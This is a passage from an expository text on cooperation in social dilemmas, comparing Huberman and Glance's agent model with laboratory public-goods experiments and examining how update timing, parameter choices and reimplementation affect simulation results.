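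But the outcome depends on how the agents learn. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied pairs of learners that remember one round and estimate the long-term value of each choice. The learners cooperated only if they gave future rewards a lot of weight, explored rarely and learned slowly, and random fluctuations in learning also helped. In a public-goods test in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a learner that simply reinforced choices that had earned high rewards reduced its contributions by only 3 per cent of its endowment over the game. In the same test, a conditional-cooperator model's contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent of its endowment, which is close to what people do.

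An agent that tried both choices often enough would discover that the bandwagon belief is wrong. In the fully cooperating group of 12, a member receives 1.5 by cooperating and 2.29 by defecting, and the others do not react. But a learner whose aspiration is below 1.5 is already satisfied and rarely tries defecting, so it too can keep cooperating without discovering the error.

### Language models as agents

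Researchers have also begun to build such groups from language models and to ask the agents what they expect. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents play a public-goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four, using four small models released in 2024. In each round an agent could contribute up to ten tokens, and each token returned 0.4 to every group member. After each round, the agents privately reported which contribution they thought was typical and which they thought was socially acceptable, and their answers were included in the next round's instructions. Asking these questions raised average contributions by between 0.58 and 1.39 tokens, depending on the model. The answers became more alike over time and helped to predict how agents would change their contributions, but they are harder to interpret than the beliefs in Huberman and Glance's model, where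 E(f) is part of the decision rule and one can change it and calculate the effect. As Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge, a language model's reported expectation may not be what produces its choice. Asking also changes the behaviour that the answer is supposed to explain. The instructions told agents that they could adjust to what others contributed and what the group seemed to expect, so any conditional cooperation may come partly from the wording. Neither question asked how others would respond to the agent's own contribution, so we cannot tell from the answers whether these agents believe in their own influence.

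## Comparing the model's beliefs with those of people in experiments

To learn how people's beliefs affect their cooperation, experimenters have to ask what people expect of others and find out separately how they act on those expectations. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, did both with 140 students in Zurich.

The students played a social dilemma in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. So b = 1.6 and c = 1 for each token contributed, and the contributor loses 0.6 tokens. Everyone had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before the experiment began.

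### What people give when they know what others give

In one part of the experiment, each student chose an ordinary contribution and then filled in a table with how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then contributed according to their table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. Any line of the table could therefore affect real earnings.

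Fischbacher and Gächter sorted the completed tables into types, most of which resemble one of Huberman and Glance's classes of belief.

| How the student responds to others' contributions | Share of students | Most similar class of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more when others give more | 55% | Bandwagon |
| Never gives anything | 23% | Flat, at a low level |
| Gives more up to a point, then less | 12% | Opportunistic |
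| No clear pattern | 10% | None |

The students resemble the model's agents only in how they respond to others' contributions. The student whose table counts gives last, after the other three contributions are fixed, so this student's contribution cannot influence them. Nor can it indicate what the others will give, because each line of the table already specifies that. An agent following Huberman and Glance's rule would enter zero on every line, but more than half of the students gave more when others gave more. Conditional cooperation therefore does not require a belief in one's own influence, although such a belief could still strengthen it when people meet repeatedly.

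### Why contributions decline

In the other part of the experiment, the students played ten rounds, and a computer reshuffled the groups after each one. In every round they chose a contribution and stated how much they expected the other three to give on average, for which they earned a small payment for accuracy. They then learned the group's total.

Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens per round. Expectations fell too, and in almost every round the students gave less on average than they expected from others. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that a student's expectation in each round was

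0.415 × what the others gave in the last round + 0.569 × the student's own last expectation + 0.118.

For example, a student who expected 10 tokens and saw the others give 6 would expect about 8.3 in the next round. The rule was much the same in the first five rounds as in the last five.

Huberman and Glance's agents, by contrast, forget their earlier readings. If they updated as the students did, the information behind their beliefs would be about 2.3 rounds old on average, even if every report arrived on time. If errors are independent from round to round, averaging in this way would also roughly halve the scatter in what an agent perceives, so a single bad reading would be less likely to make it defect.

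To find out why contributions fell, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds with the same group assignments, changing one assumption at a time. When simulated players matched their expectations exactly, contributions stayed close to 8 tokens, even with the estimated rule for updating beliefs. When players responded partly as the students had in their tables, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. Giving everyone the same average table made little difference until the last rounds, when contributions stopped falling. So contributions fell mainly because people only partly matched others. The decline would have happened without free riders, though they sped it up.

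The size of the decline follows from the estimates. In the average table, a student gave 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token that the others gave on average. The students' actual contributions were closer to their expectations than their tables implied. If the tables and expectations are combined using the weights that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated, a typical student gave about 0.77 tokens for each token expected of others, minus 0.24. Under the updating rule, expectations then fall by about 11 per cent per round. A student who began by expecting 10 tokens would expect about 3.5 in the tenth round, and contributions would fall from 7.4 tokens to 2.5.

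These responses are much flatter than those in Huberman and Glance's model. In the merged group of 12, the probability of cooperating rises so steeply around the tipping point that small disturbances grow. If people give only 0.77 tokens more for each extra token they expect, disturbances always shrink, and contributions can settle at only one level, close to zero. A large group of such people would have no tipping point or metastable cooperation, so contributions would decline gradually, as the students' did, instead of holding steady and then collapsing.

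Some people respond more steeply than the average, however. Thirteen of the 140 students matched others token for token in their tables, and a group of such people could sustain any level of contribution. Sorting people by type does seem to affect cooperation. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) reports that cooperation commonly stays high throughout experiments in which non-selfish people play among themselves.

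### Whether conditional cooperators stay that way

Fischbacher and Gächter's explanation assumes that people keep the same way of responding while their expectations fall. Their evidence is that students who filled in the table after the ten rounds gave much the same answers as those who filled it in before. But each student filled in the table only once, so nobody could see whether an individual had changed.

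Andreozzi and colleagues had 134 people in Trento fill in a similar table in each of ten rounds of a two-player game, with a random partner each round. Each player had 100 tokens and could pass on none, 50 or all of them, and the other player received three times the amount passed. One player moved first, and the other responded. Before learning their role, both players stated how much they would pass on as first mover and how they would respond to each of the three possible amounts.

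About two-thirds of participants began as conditional cooperators of some kind. Andreozzi and colleagues counted people as stable if the response pattern they chose in the first round was also the one they chose most often in the last five. Of those who started out selfish, 77.1 per cent were stable, compared with only 29.6 per cent of those who started out matching the first mover exactly. Many of these matchers became unconditional defectors, while almost nobody made the opposite change.

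Andreozzi and colleagues consider three explanations for the decline in cooperation. People who discover that others are unconditional defectors may stop cooperating with everyone. Selfish people may gradually learn that returning a stranger's generosity earns them nothing. Or people may cooperate early because they could meet the same partners again, and stop as the end approaches. To test the first explanation, they showed some first movers their partner's full response table. This made no difference to the decline, which they take as evidence that learning matters more.

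Their experiment also measured beliefs about responses by asking people, before each round, how they thought their partner would respond to each amount. Those who expected a large transfer to bring a large one in return were more likely to be conditional cooperators themselves. This is an association, and the causation could run in either direction, since people often assume that others respond as they do. After Andreozzi and colleagues controlled for these beliefs, the odds of choosing a conditionally cooperative pattern still fell by about 16 per cent per round. A model of these players would therefore need to include changes in their response rules as well as falling expectations.

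### Cooperating with computers

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West raised a more basic doubt in 2016. Andreozzi and colleagues describe them as finding that the people who cooperate conditionally are the same people who seem unable to distinguish computers from humans. They respond to a computer's contributions as they would to a person's, although a computer gains nothing from fair treatment. Some of what looks like fairness may therefore come from a mistaken idea of how to earn money.

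Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a quiz that participants had to pass before playing. They reported that only 2.5 to 4 per cent misunderstood the game, and concluded that confusion could not explain cooperation. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that in one of Wang and colleagues' two studies, 74 per cent of participants still got Burton-Chellew and colleagues' original comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz. Participants also contributed more when the other players did, even when those players were computers.

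The percentages differ so much because the tests differ. People who can retry a quiz until they pass may learn the answers without understanding what follows from them. Asking people whether they understood is an even weaker test. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 per cent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and contributions were not spread evenly, as random choices would be. But confused choices can also follow a pattern. In Andreozzi and colleagues' data, the people most likely to change their minds were those whose first answers most neatly fit a pattern of fairness.

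Most experiments show people both what others gave and what they themselves earned. This makes it impossible to tell whether contributions decline because disappointed cooperators react to what others gave or because confused players learn from their own earnings. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) provided the two kinds of information separately to 616 participants in Switzerland to try to separate these explanations. They concluded that learning from one's own earnings mattered more.

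A modeller chooses between agents whose expectations change and agents that learn from payoffs. Both kinds of agent contribute less over time, but they respond differently to changes in what they can see. Hiding others' contributions should slow the decline if disappointment causes it, whereas hiding people's own earnings should slow it if the cause is learning.

### Do people believe they influence others?

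None of this tests the central belief in Huberman and Glance's model, which is about how others will respond to one's own choice. Fischbacher and Gächter's students predicted only how much three other people would give. The experimenters reshuffled the groups to stop students from influencing one another's later choices, but this did not remove such influence completely, since students had a 72 per cent chance of meeting a given player again, though they never knew when they did. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that students may have given more than their tables implied in order to raise expectations among the participants as a whole. The extra giving was larger in the first half of the experiment, when any such influence would have had more time to benefit them.

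An obvious test is to compare fixed groups with reshuffled ones, because people have more reason to set an example if they will meet the same people again. Some experiments have found more cooperation in fixed groups, others more in reshuffled groups, and others no difference. The comparison is imperfect because members of a fixed group also learn about one another, in addition to influencing one another.

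Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009), in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation*, found a cleaner way to stop participants from influencing one another. They put 36 people in Bari into fixed groups of three for ten rounds. Each unit contributed returned half a unit to every member of the group. Half of the participants learned what their partners had given after each round. The other half learned this only at the end, so they could not respond to one another's contributions. Without this feedback, a person who contributes only to influence others should give nothing.

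| | Others' contributions shown | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|
| First contribution, share of endowment | 35.2% | 39.2% |
| Average contribution over ten rounds | 24.4% | 41.4% |
| Average expected from partners | 32.6% | 51.0% |

People who could not see their partners' contributions gave more, and their contributions did not decline. The averages over ten rounds don't fairly test belief in influence, because people who could see their partners' contributions also had more reason to be disappointed. First contributions are a better test because nobody had seen anything yet. If belief in influence were a major reason for giving, people whose partners would see their contribution should have started higher. They started slightly lower, but with 18 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also cannot settle the argument about confusion, because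 people who saw no contributions saw no earnings either.

### When others can follow

People have better reason to believe they influence others when they choose first and the others see their choice. In experiments where one group member contributes before the rest, first movers give more than later movers. Later movers also give more when the first mover has given more, so a first mover who expects to be followed is at least partly right. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025) reports both patterns as robust.

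Their own experiment tested a theory by Gallice and Monzón in which even purely selfish people cooperate because they hope others will follow their example. Five players choose one after another. Each sees what the previous two did, but players from the third onwards don't know their position. When all have chosen, each player is paired with each of the other four. Two cooperators earn 500 tokens each, and two defectors earn 100 each. If a defector is paired with a cooperator, the defector earns 600 and the cooperator earns 50.

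Suppose everyone cooperates unless they see a defection. A player who sees two cooperators can earn 4 × 500 = 2,000 by cooperating. If she defects, she earns 600 from each player before her but only 100 from each player after her, because they will defect too. She could be third, fourth or fifth, so on average three players have gone before her and defecting is worth 3 × 600 + 100 = 1,900. She should therefore cooperate. If she knew she was last, she would earn 4 × 600 = 2,400 by defecting, because no later player could respond by defecting.

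Anwar and colleagues had 85 people at Lancaster play ten rounds and state what they would do in each situation they might face. Of those who did not know their position, 41 per cent cooperated after seeing two defectors, 37 per cent after seeing one defector and one cooperator, and 38 per cent after seeing two cooperators. (A table in the paper gives 44 per cent for the last figure, but only 38 is consistent with the overall averages.) None of these differences was significant. The theory predicts 0, 0 and 100 per cent.

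One result does fit the idea that people believe their choices influence others. Players cooperated 53 per cent of the time when they knew they were moving first, more often than later players did even after seeing two others cooperate. The first players had the most people left to influence, though they also had not seen anyone defect.

Anwar and colleagues then estimated which kind of reasoning best described each participant. Most were free riders, about 30 per cent fitted Gallice and Monzón's theory, and about 10 per cent always cooperated. In a related experiment with a public good, about a quarter fitted the theory, but most of the others were conditional cooperators. People who fit the theory and conditional cooperators both cooperate after seeing two cooperators, so the classification depends heavily on what people do after seeing one cooperator and one defector. Participants were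 not asked whether they believed they could influence others, so the 30 per cent is an estimate of how many acted as if they did.

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had 24 people at a time play on a network, where each person's contribution benefited only that person and their neighbours. In some games they planted artificial players who always gave everything or always gave nothing. People generally responded as conditional cooperators, but the positive effect of a generous player reached only direct neighbours. Huberman and Glance's agents, by contrast, expect the effect of a single choice to eventually spread to the whole group.

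### Group size with two kinds of payoff

The model's predictions about group size are easier to test than its beliefs. Larger groups should cooperate less if the total benefit b stays fixed, but not necessarily if each contributor's own return b/n stays fixed. In *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, Shank, Kashima and colleagues tested both cases in one experiment with 390 people, recruited online and put into 99 groups of two or five. In each of 31 rounds, everyone chose whether to keep or contribute 100 points.

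The table lists their six conditions in order of Huberman and Glance's cooperation threshold, E_crit, taking the cost of a contribution as 1. The threshold depends on how far ahead people look (H) and how often they reconsider (α). Nobody measured either, so the table gives E_crit multiplied by Hα.

| Group size | Total benefit b | Own return b/n | E_crit × Hα | Observed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
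| 5 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 63% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 35% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 5.7 | 24% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 19 | 16% |

The predicted order is almost exactly right. Cooperation was about 60 per cent in the three conditions with low thresholds and fell steadily across the other three. With b fixed at 1.6, cooperation fell from 63 per cent in groups of two to 24 per cent in groups of five. With the own return fixed at 0.60, the larger groups cooperated more, 60 per cent compared with 35. The formula, which Huberman and Glance derived without any data from people, correctly predicts the effect of group size in both cases. It does not explain why cooperation never came close to 0 or 100 per cent.

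Shank and colleagues reproduced the same pattern without any belief about influence. Their simulated agents assume that everyone else will repeat their last choice. They care about three things: their own points (with a weight of 0.2), the average points of the others (0.5), and how equal the two are (0.3). Suppose that a share x of the others cooperated in the last round, and let r be the own return b/n. By cooperating instead of defecting, an agent loses 1 − r itself, gives each of the others r, and changes equality by 2x − 1. It cooperates if

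−0.2(1 − r) + 0.5r + 0.3(2x − 1) > 0, or 0.7r + 0.6x > 0.5.

When r is 0.80, such an agent cooperates whatever the others did. In a group of five, it cooperates only if it has seen at least one of the four others cooperate when r is 0.60, two when r is 0.32, and three when r is 0.24. So these agents are conditional cooperators whose threshold comes from their preferences. To match the data, Shank and colleagues also made a third of the agents unconditional defectors and gave every agent a 10 per cent chance of choosing at random in each round. Of the 67 combinations of weights they tried, only this one reproduced the pattern.

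The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both rank the conditions in nearly the same order. However, Huberman and Glance's threshold falls when people expect to interact for longer, while Shank and colleagues' agents consider only the present round. Varying the expected number of rounds along with group size would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Groups of five also recovered more from low cooperation when the own return was higher. After a round with at most one contributor, an average of about 0.7 people contributed in the next round when the own return was 0.24 or 0.32, compared with 1.7 when it was 0.60 and 2.3 when it was 0.80. This fits the idea that universal defection is less stable when the threshold is low, but people may also simply be more willing to try again when contributing costs them less.

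### Group size with the temptation held constant

Larger groups may cooperate less because free riding earns more in them, or because it is harder to trust more people. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) uses payoffs designed to rule out the first reason. In its basic game, a player who cooperates loses 4 points and gives the other players 8 points in total, whatever the size of the group. Everyone earns 14 if all cooperate and 10 if all defect, a lone defector earns 18, and a lone cooperator earns 6. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average.

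Cooperation still fell as groups grew, from an average of 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine across three versions of the payoffs. Full cooperation was fairly common in groups of two and three and almost absent in groups of four or more. Over 21 games, people learned to cooperate in the small groups but not in the larger ones.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to uncertainty about what the other players plan to do. Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until someone defects. Cooperation then lasts only if all the others start out cooperating. If each of them does so with probability one half, the chance that they all do is 1/2 in a pair and 1/256 in a group of nine. Because the game was likely to continue from one moment to the next, cooperating is worth trying in a pair even if a player sees only a 0.2 per cent chance that the other will start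 out cooperating. By their formula, the required chance for each other player rises to about 12 per cent in a group of four and 45 per cent in a group of nine.

Huberman and Glance's model predicts an effect in the same direction, but for a different reason. With these payoffs, its threshold is n/(Hα), which grows in proportion to group size. The prediction for a given size also depends on α, the rate at which people expect others to reconsider. With a horizon H of 60 seconds and one reconsideration per second, the threshold for a group of nine is only 0.15, and bandwagon agents could easily cooperate. With one reconsideration every ten seconds, the threshold is 0.67 for a group of four, where defection becomes the long-run state, and 1.5 for a group of nine, where cooperation is impossible. The predictions at the slower rate are much like the experimental results, but the match would be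 weak evidence for the model if α were chosen after seeing those results.

The model also gives people only two choices. In another version of the experiment, Martínez-Martínez and Normann let players choose any level from full defection to full cooperation. Cooperation was much lower, even in pairs, although the extra choices might have helped groups to build trust in small steps. Too few players were willing to raise their level first and wait for others to follow. People who firmly believed that others would follow would have had good reason to go first.

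### Fitting models to what people do

Researchers have also estimated the weights in Gavrilets's model, in which people balance their payoff against their own norm, what they think others approve of and what they expect others to do. In an experiment run in Spain and China, with about 150 people in each version, participants drew points from a shared resource once a day for 35 days, in groups of six that changed daily. Each person could take up to 30 points a day. The group did best if everyone took 14, while purely selfish players would each have ended up taking 24.

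In both countries, people's own norms and their expectations of others' behaviour influenced their decisions most, and payoffs and expected approval least. The Chinese participants took more from the resource than the Spanish ones. They relied more on what they saw others do, so their expectations rose further as extraction increased. Greater concern for payoffs does not explain the difference, since payoffs had significantly less weight for the Chinese participants when nobody advised them how much to take.

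Gavrilets's equations predict that norms, expectations and actions will all converge if people keep adjusting them. Among participants, expectations followed actions closely, but personal norms stayed well below what people took because some never changed their view of what was right. A model with a single rule for revising beliefs would not describe these participants.

In *An Agent-Based Model of the Interaction between Inequality, Trust, and Communication*, Janssen, DeCaro and Lee (2022) fitted a simulation to behaviour that changes from second to second. In the experiment they used, 41 groups of four people moved figures around an on-screen grid and collected tokens worth two cents each. New tokens were more likely to appear next to existing ones, so a group that harvested too quickly destroyed its own supply. The nine rounds lasted four minutes each, and players could message one another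 only in rounds four to six.

Before they could talk, players raced to collect tokens, taking 74 per cent of the harvest in the first minute. In the later rounds they took about 21 per cent in the first minute and 40 per cent in the last, when there was no longer any reason to wait. They remained fairly restrained in the final three rounds, even though they could no longer talk. Players rated their trust in one another after the third and sixth rounds, and most groups' ratings rose from low to high.

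The simulated agents decide where and how fast to move and whether to harvest. Their trust depends on how others harvest and on whether the group has talked. The model fit best with a few selfish agents, a few altruistic ones, and a majority who were sensitive to inequality and would cooperate if others did. Fischbacher and Gächter also found, in a very different kind of dilemma, that conditional cooperators were the largest group.

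But the model does not explain why talking helps. Janssen and colleagues gave communication the same effect on trust in every group, although the real groups talked about different things and performed differently. As Shank and colleagues' data illustrate, a good fit also does not show that people act for the same reasons as the agents. Janssen (2022) published the program in *Communication and Trust in a Commons Dilemma Experiment*, so others can test whether a different mix of agents or a different rule for trust would fit the same harvests equally well.

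## Testing whether a result depends on how the model was built

A published program lets other people change an assumption and check whether the result still holds. The rule for when agents reconsider whether to cooperate is a good one to change first, because modellers often choose it for convenience and it can determine the outcome.

### Changing who updates when

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed one player on each square of a grid. Each player cooperates or defects, and plays a prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and with itself. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.85 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Each player then copies the highest earner among its neighbours and itself, with all players updating at the same time. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter about this model, describes clusters of cooperators and defectors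 that expand, collide and break up. From most starting patterns, the share of cooperators ends up fluctuating around 32 per cent.

Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), repeated one of these experiments on a 99 × 99 grid with a single defector in the middle. When all players updated at once, cooperators and defectors still coexisted in an intricate symmetrical pattern after 217 generations, but when players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. Updating one at a time led to universal defection from every starting pattern that contained at least one defector.

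A straight border between cooperators and defectors shows why. A cooperator on the border has three defecting neighbours and earns 6, while a defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 5.55. If everyone updates at once, all the defectors along the border copy the cooperators, and cooperation advances by a row. If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and earn 7.4, more than any cooperator near them. They therefore keep defecting, and the one that switched soon switches back. Cooperators can advance along a straight border only if a whole row switches together. Defectors can advance without switching together. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 9.25, more than any cooperator can, so its neighbours copy it whether or not everyone updates at once.

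Huberman and Glance objected to simultaneous updating because societies rarely have a clock that makes everyone act at once. They also tried updating players one at a time using old scores, and found that longer delays led to more cooperation. This fits the explanation above, because a convert's neighbours keep acting for a while as if it had not switched.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied to Huberman and Glance in 1994. Huberman and Glance had tested only one combination of payoffs, according to Grilo and Correia's *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2007). Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May varied the payoffs, the timing and how strictly players copied the most successful neighbour. They found that cooperation could last under many conditions, including when players updated one at a time. However, they presented the results as pictures of the grid,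 which made the effect of timing hard to measure.

To measure the effect of update timing, Grilo and Correia gave each player a fixed probability of updating at each step, which they called the synchrony rate. At a rate of 1 everyone updates together, and at very low rates players update almost one at a time. They considered both extremes artificial, since real decisions take time and overlap. Changing the rate by 0.1 usually changed the share of cooperators by less than 0.1, but there were exceptions. In one case, the share differed by only 0.02 between rates of 1 and 0.1 but by 0.23 between rates of 1 and 0.5, so a modeller who tested only the highest and lowest rates would have concluded that timing hardly mattered.

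Simultaneous updating helped cooperation when players strictly copied their best neighbour, as in Nowak and May's model, and tended to hurt it when they copied more loosely. In *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner’s Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, Grilo and Correia traced most of the effect of timing to the imitation rule. Cooperation was about the same at every synchrony rate under one popular rule, in which a player looks at one random neighbour and may copy it only if it earned more. When they altered this rule so that players sometimes copied less successful neighbours, timing began to matter. When they altered another rule so that players could no longer copy less successful neighbours, timing mattered much less, except where players already copied their best neighbour almost every time.

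So the criticism was right about the 32 per cent, which depends on simultaneous updating, but not about the broader claim that cooperation can survive among neighbours on a grid. Results are also mixed for the Snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. EvoLudo, a collection of interactive tutorials, reports that when players choose a probability of cooperating, placing them on a grid reduces cooperation if they update together and increases it if they don't. When players can only cooperate or defect, it reports that a grid fails to promote cooperation under either timing. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) studied pairs who take turns instead of choosing together, and found that mutual cooperation still evolves under a wide range of conditions.

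Huberman and Glance's belief-based agents don't imitate anyone, so the effect of update timing has to be tested separately for them. In the merged group of 12 bandwagon agents with H = 9.5, p = 0.93 and up-to-date information, cooperation lasts about 620 steps on average when agents wake one at a time, and about 6,100 when all 12 reconsider together at every step. Simultaneous updating ends every mistaken defection after exactly one step unless the agent misreads the group again. With random waking times, some mistakes last for several steps, so more of them can accumulate. The group ends in defection either way, so timing doesn't change the long-run state.

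For opportunistic agents, the outcome can depend on whether they update one at a time or all at once. In the group of ten with H = 10 and no errors, agents cooperate when they see between two and eight cooperators. If they update one at a time, the number of cooperators settles at eight or nine. If they update together, starting with five cooperators, everyone sees five and cooperates. Everyone then sees ten and defects, and after that everyone sees none and keeps defecting. Under simultaneous updating, the group reaches universal defection within two steps from any starting point. Simultaneous updating therefore destroys the cooperation that one-at-a-time updating sustains in this model, the reverse of what happened on Nowak and May's grid.

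The right timing for updates depends on what the model represents. *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* updates all players at once when generations do not overlap and one at a time when they do. In most of the laboratory experiments on public goods, people chose simultaneously in rounds, so a model meant to reproduce them should update everyone at once. Listeners who can donate to a radio station at any time are closer to Huberman and Glance's agents, who update at different times.

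Models that update players one at a time can still differ in when they recalculate payoffs. *Introducing a graph topology for robust cooperation* distinguishes a version that recalculates everyone's payoff after each change from one in which each player's payoff stays the same until that player updates. In the second version, players compare themselves with others whose payoffs may be out of date, much as in Huberman and Glance's test with delays.

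### Moving a parameter slightly

In the group of 12, the threshold E_crit is a fraction (12 − 2.5)/(1.5H) of the group, or 76/H contributions. At H = 9.5 the threshold is exactly eight, so eight contributions produce a tie and agents toss a coin. Eight contributions are too few at H = 9.4, where the threshold is 8.09, but enough at H = 9.6, where it is 7.92.

In a fully cooperating group, an agent sees exactly eight contributions with probability 0.0066 and fewer than eight with probability 0.0009. Its chance of mistakenly defecting is 0.0042 at H = 9.5, but this rises to 0.0066 + 0.0009 = 0.0075 at H = 9.4 and falls to 0.0009 at H = 9.6.

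The effect on how long cooperation lasts is much larger. The table gives the average wait with up-to-date information.

| Horizon H | Contributions an agent must see | Chance of mistaken defection | Average time before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 to 8.4 | 10 | 0.047 | about 7 |
| 8.5 to 9.4 | 9 | 0.0075 | about 105 |
| 9.5 | 8, with a coin toss | 0.0042 | about 620 |
| 9.6 to 10.8 | 8 | 0.0009 | about 95,000 |

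Lengthening the horizon H by about 2 per cent, from 9.4 to 9.6, makes cooperation last 900 times longer, but lengthening it further to 10.8 makes no difference. The waiting time changes in steps because agents count whole contributions, and Huberman and Glance happened to run their experiment at the edge of a step. Raising b from 2.5 to 2.51 would have had the same effect as raising H to 9.6.

The reported average of about 5,000 steps, for agents whose information was one time unit old, therefore applies only to a single set of parameter values. It can't be used to estimate how long a group of about 12 agents with a horizon of about 9.5 will cooperate. The conclusion that a metastable state can last a long time and end abruptly does not depend on these exact values, although some of the comparisons do.

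For example, Huberman and Glance found that giving agents slightly different thresholds shortened the average duration of cooperation from 5,000 steps to 1,300. In the uniform group, all 12 agents are exactly at a tie, whereas in the diverse group almost none are. At H = 9.4, the uniform group would cooperate for roughly 850 steps, about a sixth as long as at 9.5, if the effect is the same with delayed information as without. The diverse group's duration would hardly change, because the average threshold would shift by 0.007, which is small next to the spread of 0.074. Diversity would then appear to prolong cooperation instead of shortening it.

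Tied payoffs also cause problems in grid models. In *Robustness and fragility*, another chapter of the textbook, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) ask readers to run Nowak and May's model without self-play, with a defector earning 1.3999, 1.4 or 1.4001 from a cooperator. At exactly 1.4, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 7, the same as a cooperator with seven. A computer that adds 1.4 five times doesn't get exactly 7, so they also ask readers to find equivalent whole-number payoffs, which show whether a strange result comes from the model or from rounding.

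### Rebuilding the program

Running the original program again repeats any mistakes in it. A stronger check is for someone else to write a new program from the published description.

In 2005 José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo, who also co-wrote the textbook, did this for a well-known model of social norms published by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in 1986. Axelrod's model has 20 agents, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness between 0 and 1. Each agent has four opportunities to defect per generation. It defects if its boldness is higher than the probability that any given agent will see the defection, which is set at random for each opportunity. A defector gains 3, and each other agent loses 1. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The defector then loses 9 and the punisher loses 2. Agents with high scores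 leave more offspring, and traits occasionally mutate.

Axelrod also tried a version with "metanorms", in which agents can punish those who see a defection and don't punish it. He ran it five times for 100 generations, and a norm against defection took hold every time. Galán and Izquierdo found that they could get the opposite results by running the model longer, slightly changing some parameters, or changing arbitrary assumptions such as how scores determine the number of offspring.

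A short calculation suggests why the length of the runs matters. Once boldness has fallen to zero, nobody defects, so vengefulness has no effect on scores and can drift. Suppose a mutant then appears with boldness of 1/7, the lowest level above zero. It defects only when the chance of being seen is below 1/7, so that chance averages 1/14 when it defects. With 19 possible witnesses, its expected loss per defection is 9 × 19/14, or about 12, times the average vengefulness. Defecting gains it 3, so it benefits on average if average vengefulness has drifted below about 0.25. A run of 100 generations can easily end before this happens, and five such runs provide little evidence of how often it does.

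Rebuilding a model also exposes choices that its description leaves open. Huberman and Glance write that an agent's attempt to cooperate fails with probability 1 − p. Under that wording, a programmer could draw new errors every time an agent looks at the group, as in the calculations above, or draw an error once, when an agent makes its choice, and keep it until that agent next reconsiders. If errors last, several agents in a row can see the same failures and all defect. The average time before cooperation collapses in the group of 12 then falls from about 620 steps to about 75.

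Exact calculations help to catch such differences. *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods* (2014) concludes that simulations can predict outcomes that equations cannot, but that mathematics is crucial for validating them. Someone rebuilding Huberman and Glance's model can first run it without delay, which should give an average close to 620. An average near 75 would suggest that the program keeps old errors, and one near 6,100 that it updates all the agents together. The delayed version is harder to check this way. Its reported average of about 5,000 is close to what simultaneous updating gives without delay, so matching it would not prove that the program was right.

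### Changing several things together

Changing one assumption at a time can make a result look more fragile or more robust than it is. Izquierdo and colleagues made four changes, each separately, to Nowak and May's model with the temptation (what a defector earns from a cooperator) set to 1.85.

| Change | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| 4 per cent of choices are random | Falls from 32 to 15 per cent |
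| 5 per cent of choices are random | Falls to 3 per cent, nearly all of it from the random choices |
| Players do not play themselves | None emerges |
| Players update one after another | None survives |
| Two defectors earn 0.1 each instead of 0 | None emerges |

After the third and fifth changes in the table, a few clusters could survive if nearly everyone cooperated at the start, but a little randomness removed them. When the temptation was lowered to 1.3, more than half the players cooperated, even with all the changes made together and 5 per cent of choices random. How much the other assumptions matter therefore depends on the temptation. Varying them only at 1.85 would miss this and could wrongly suggest that cooperation on a grid is an accident of programming.

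A sweep over combinations of parameters can find such interactions. In their study of imitation rules, Grilo and Correia tested every combination of five network structures, ten synchrony rates, 11 temptation values and eight noise levels. They ran each of the 4,400 combinations 30 times, making 132,000 runs for one imitation rule. To compare the results, they calculated how much cooperation varied across synchrony rates at each temptation value and added up the 11 figures. They acknowledge that a single total can hide information. For one rule, the total fell once noise passed a certain level, which hid the growing effect of timing in cases where cooperators and defectors coexisted.

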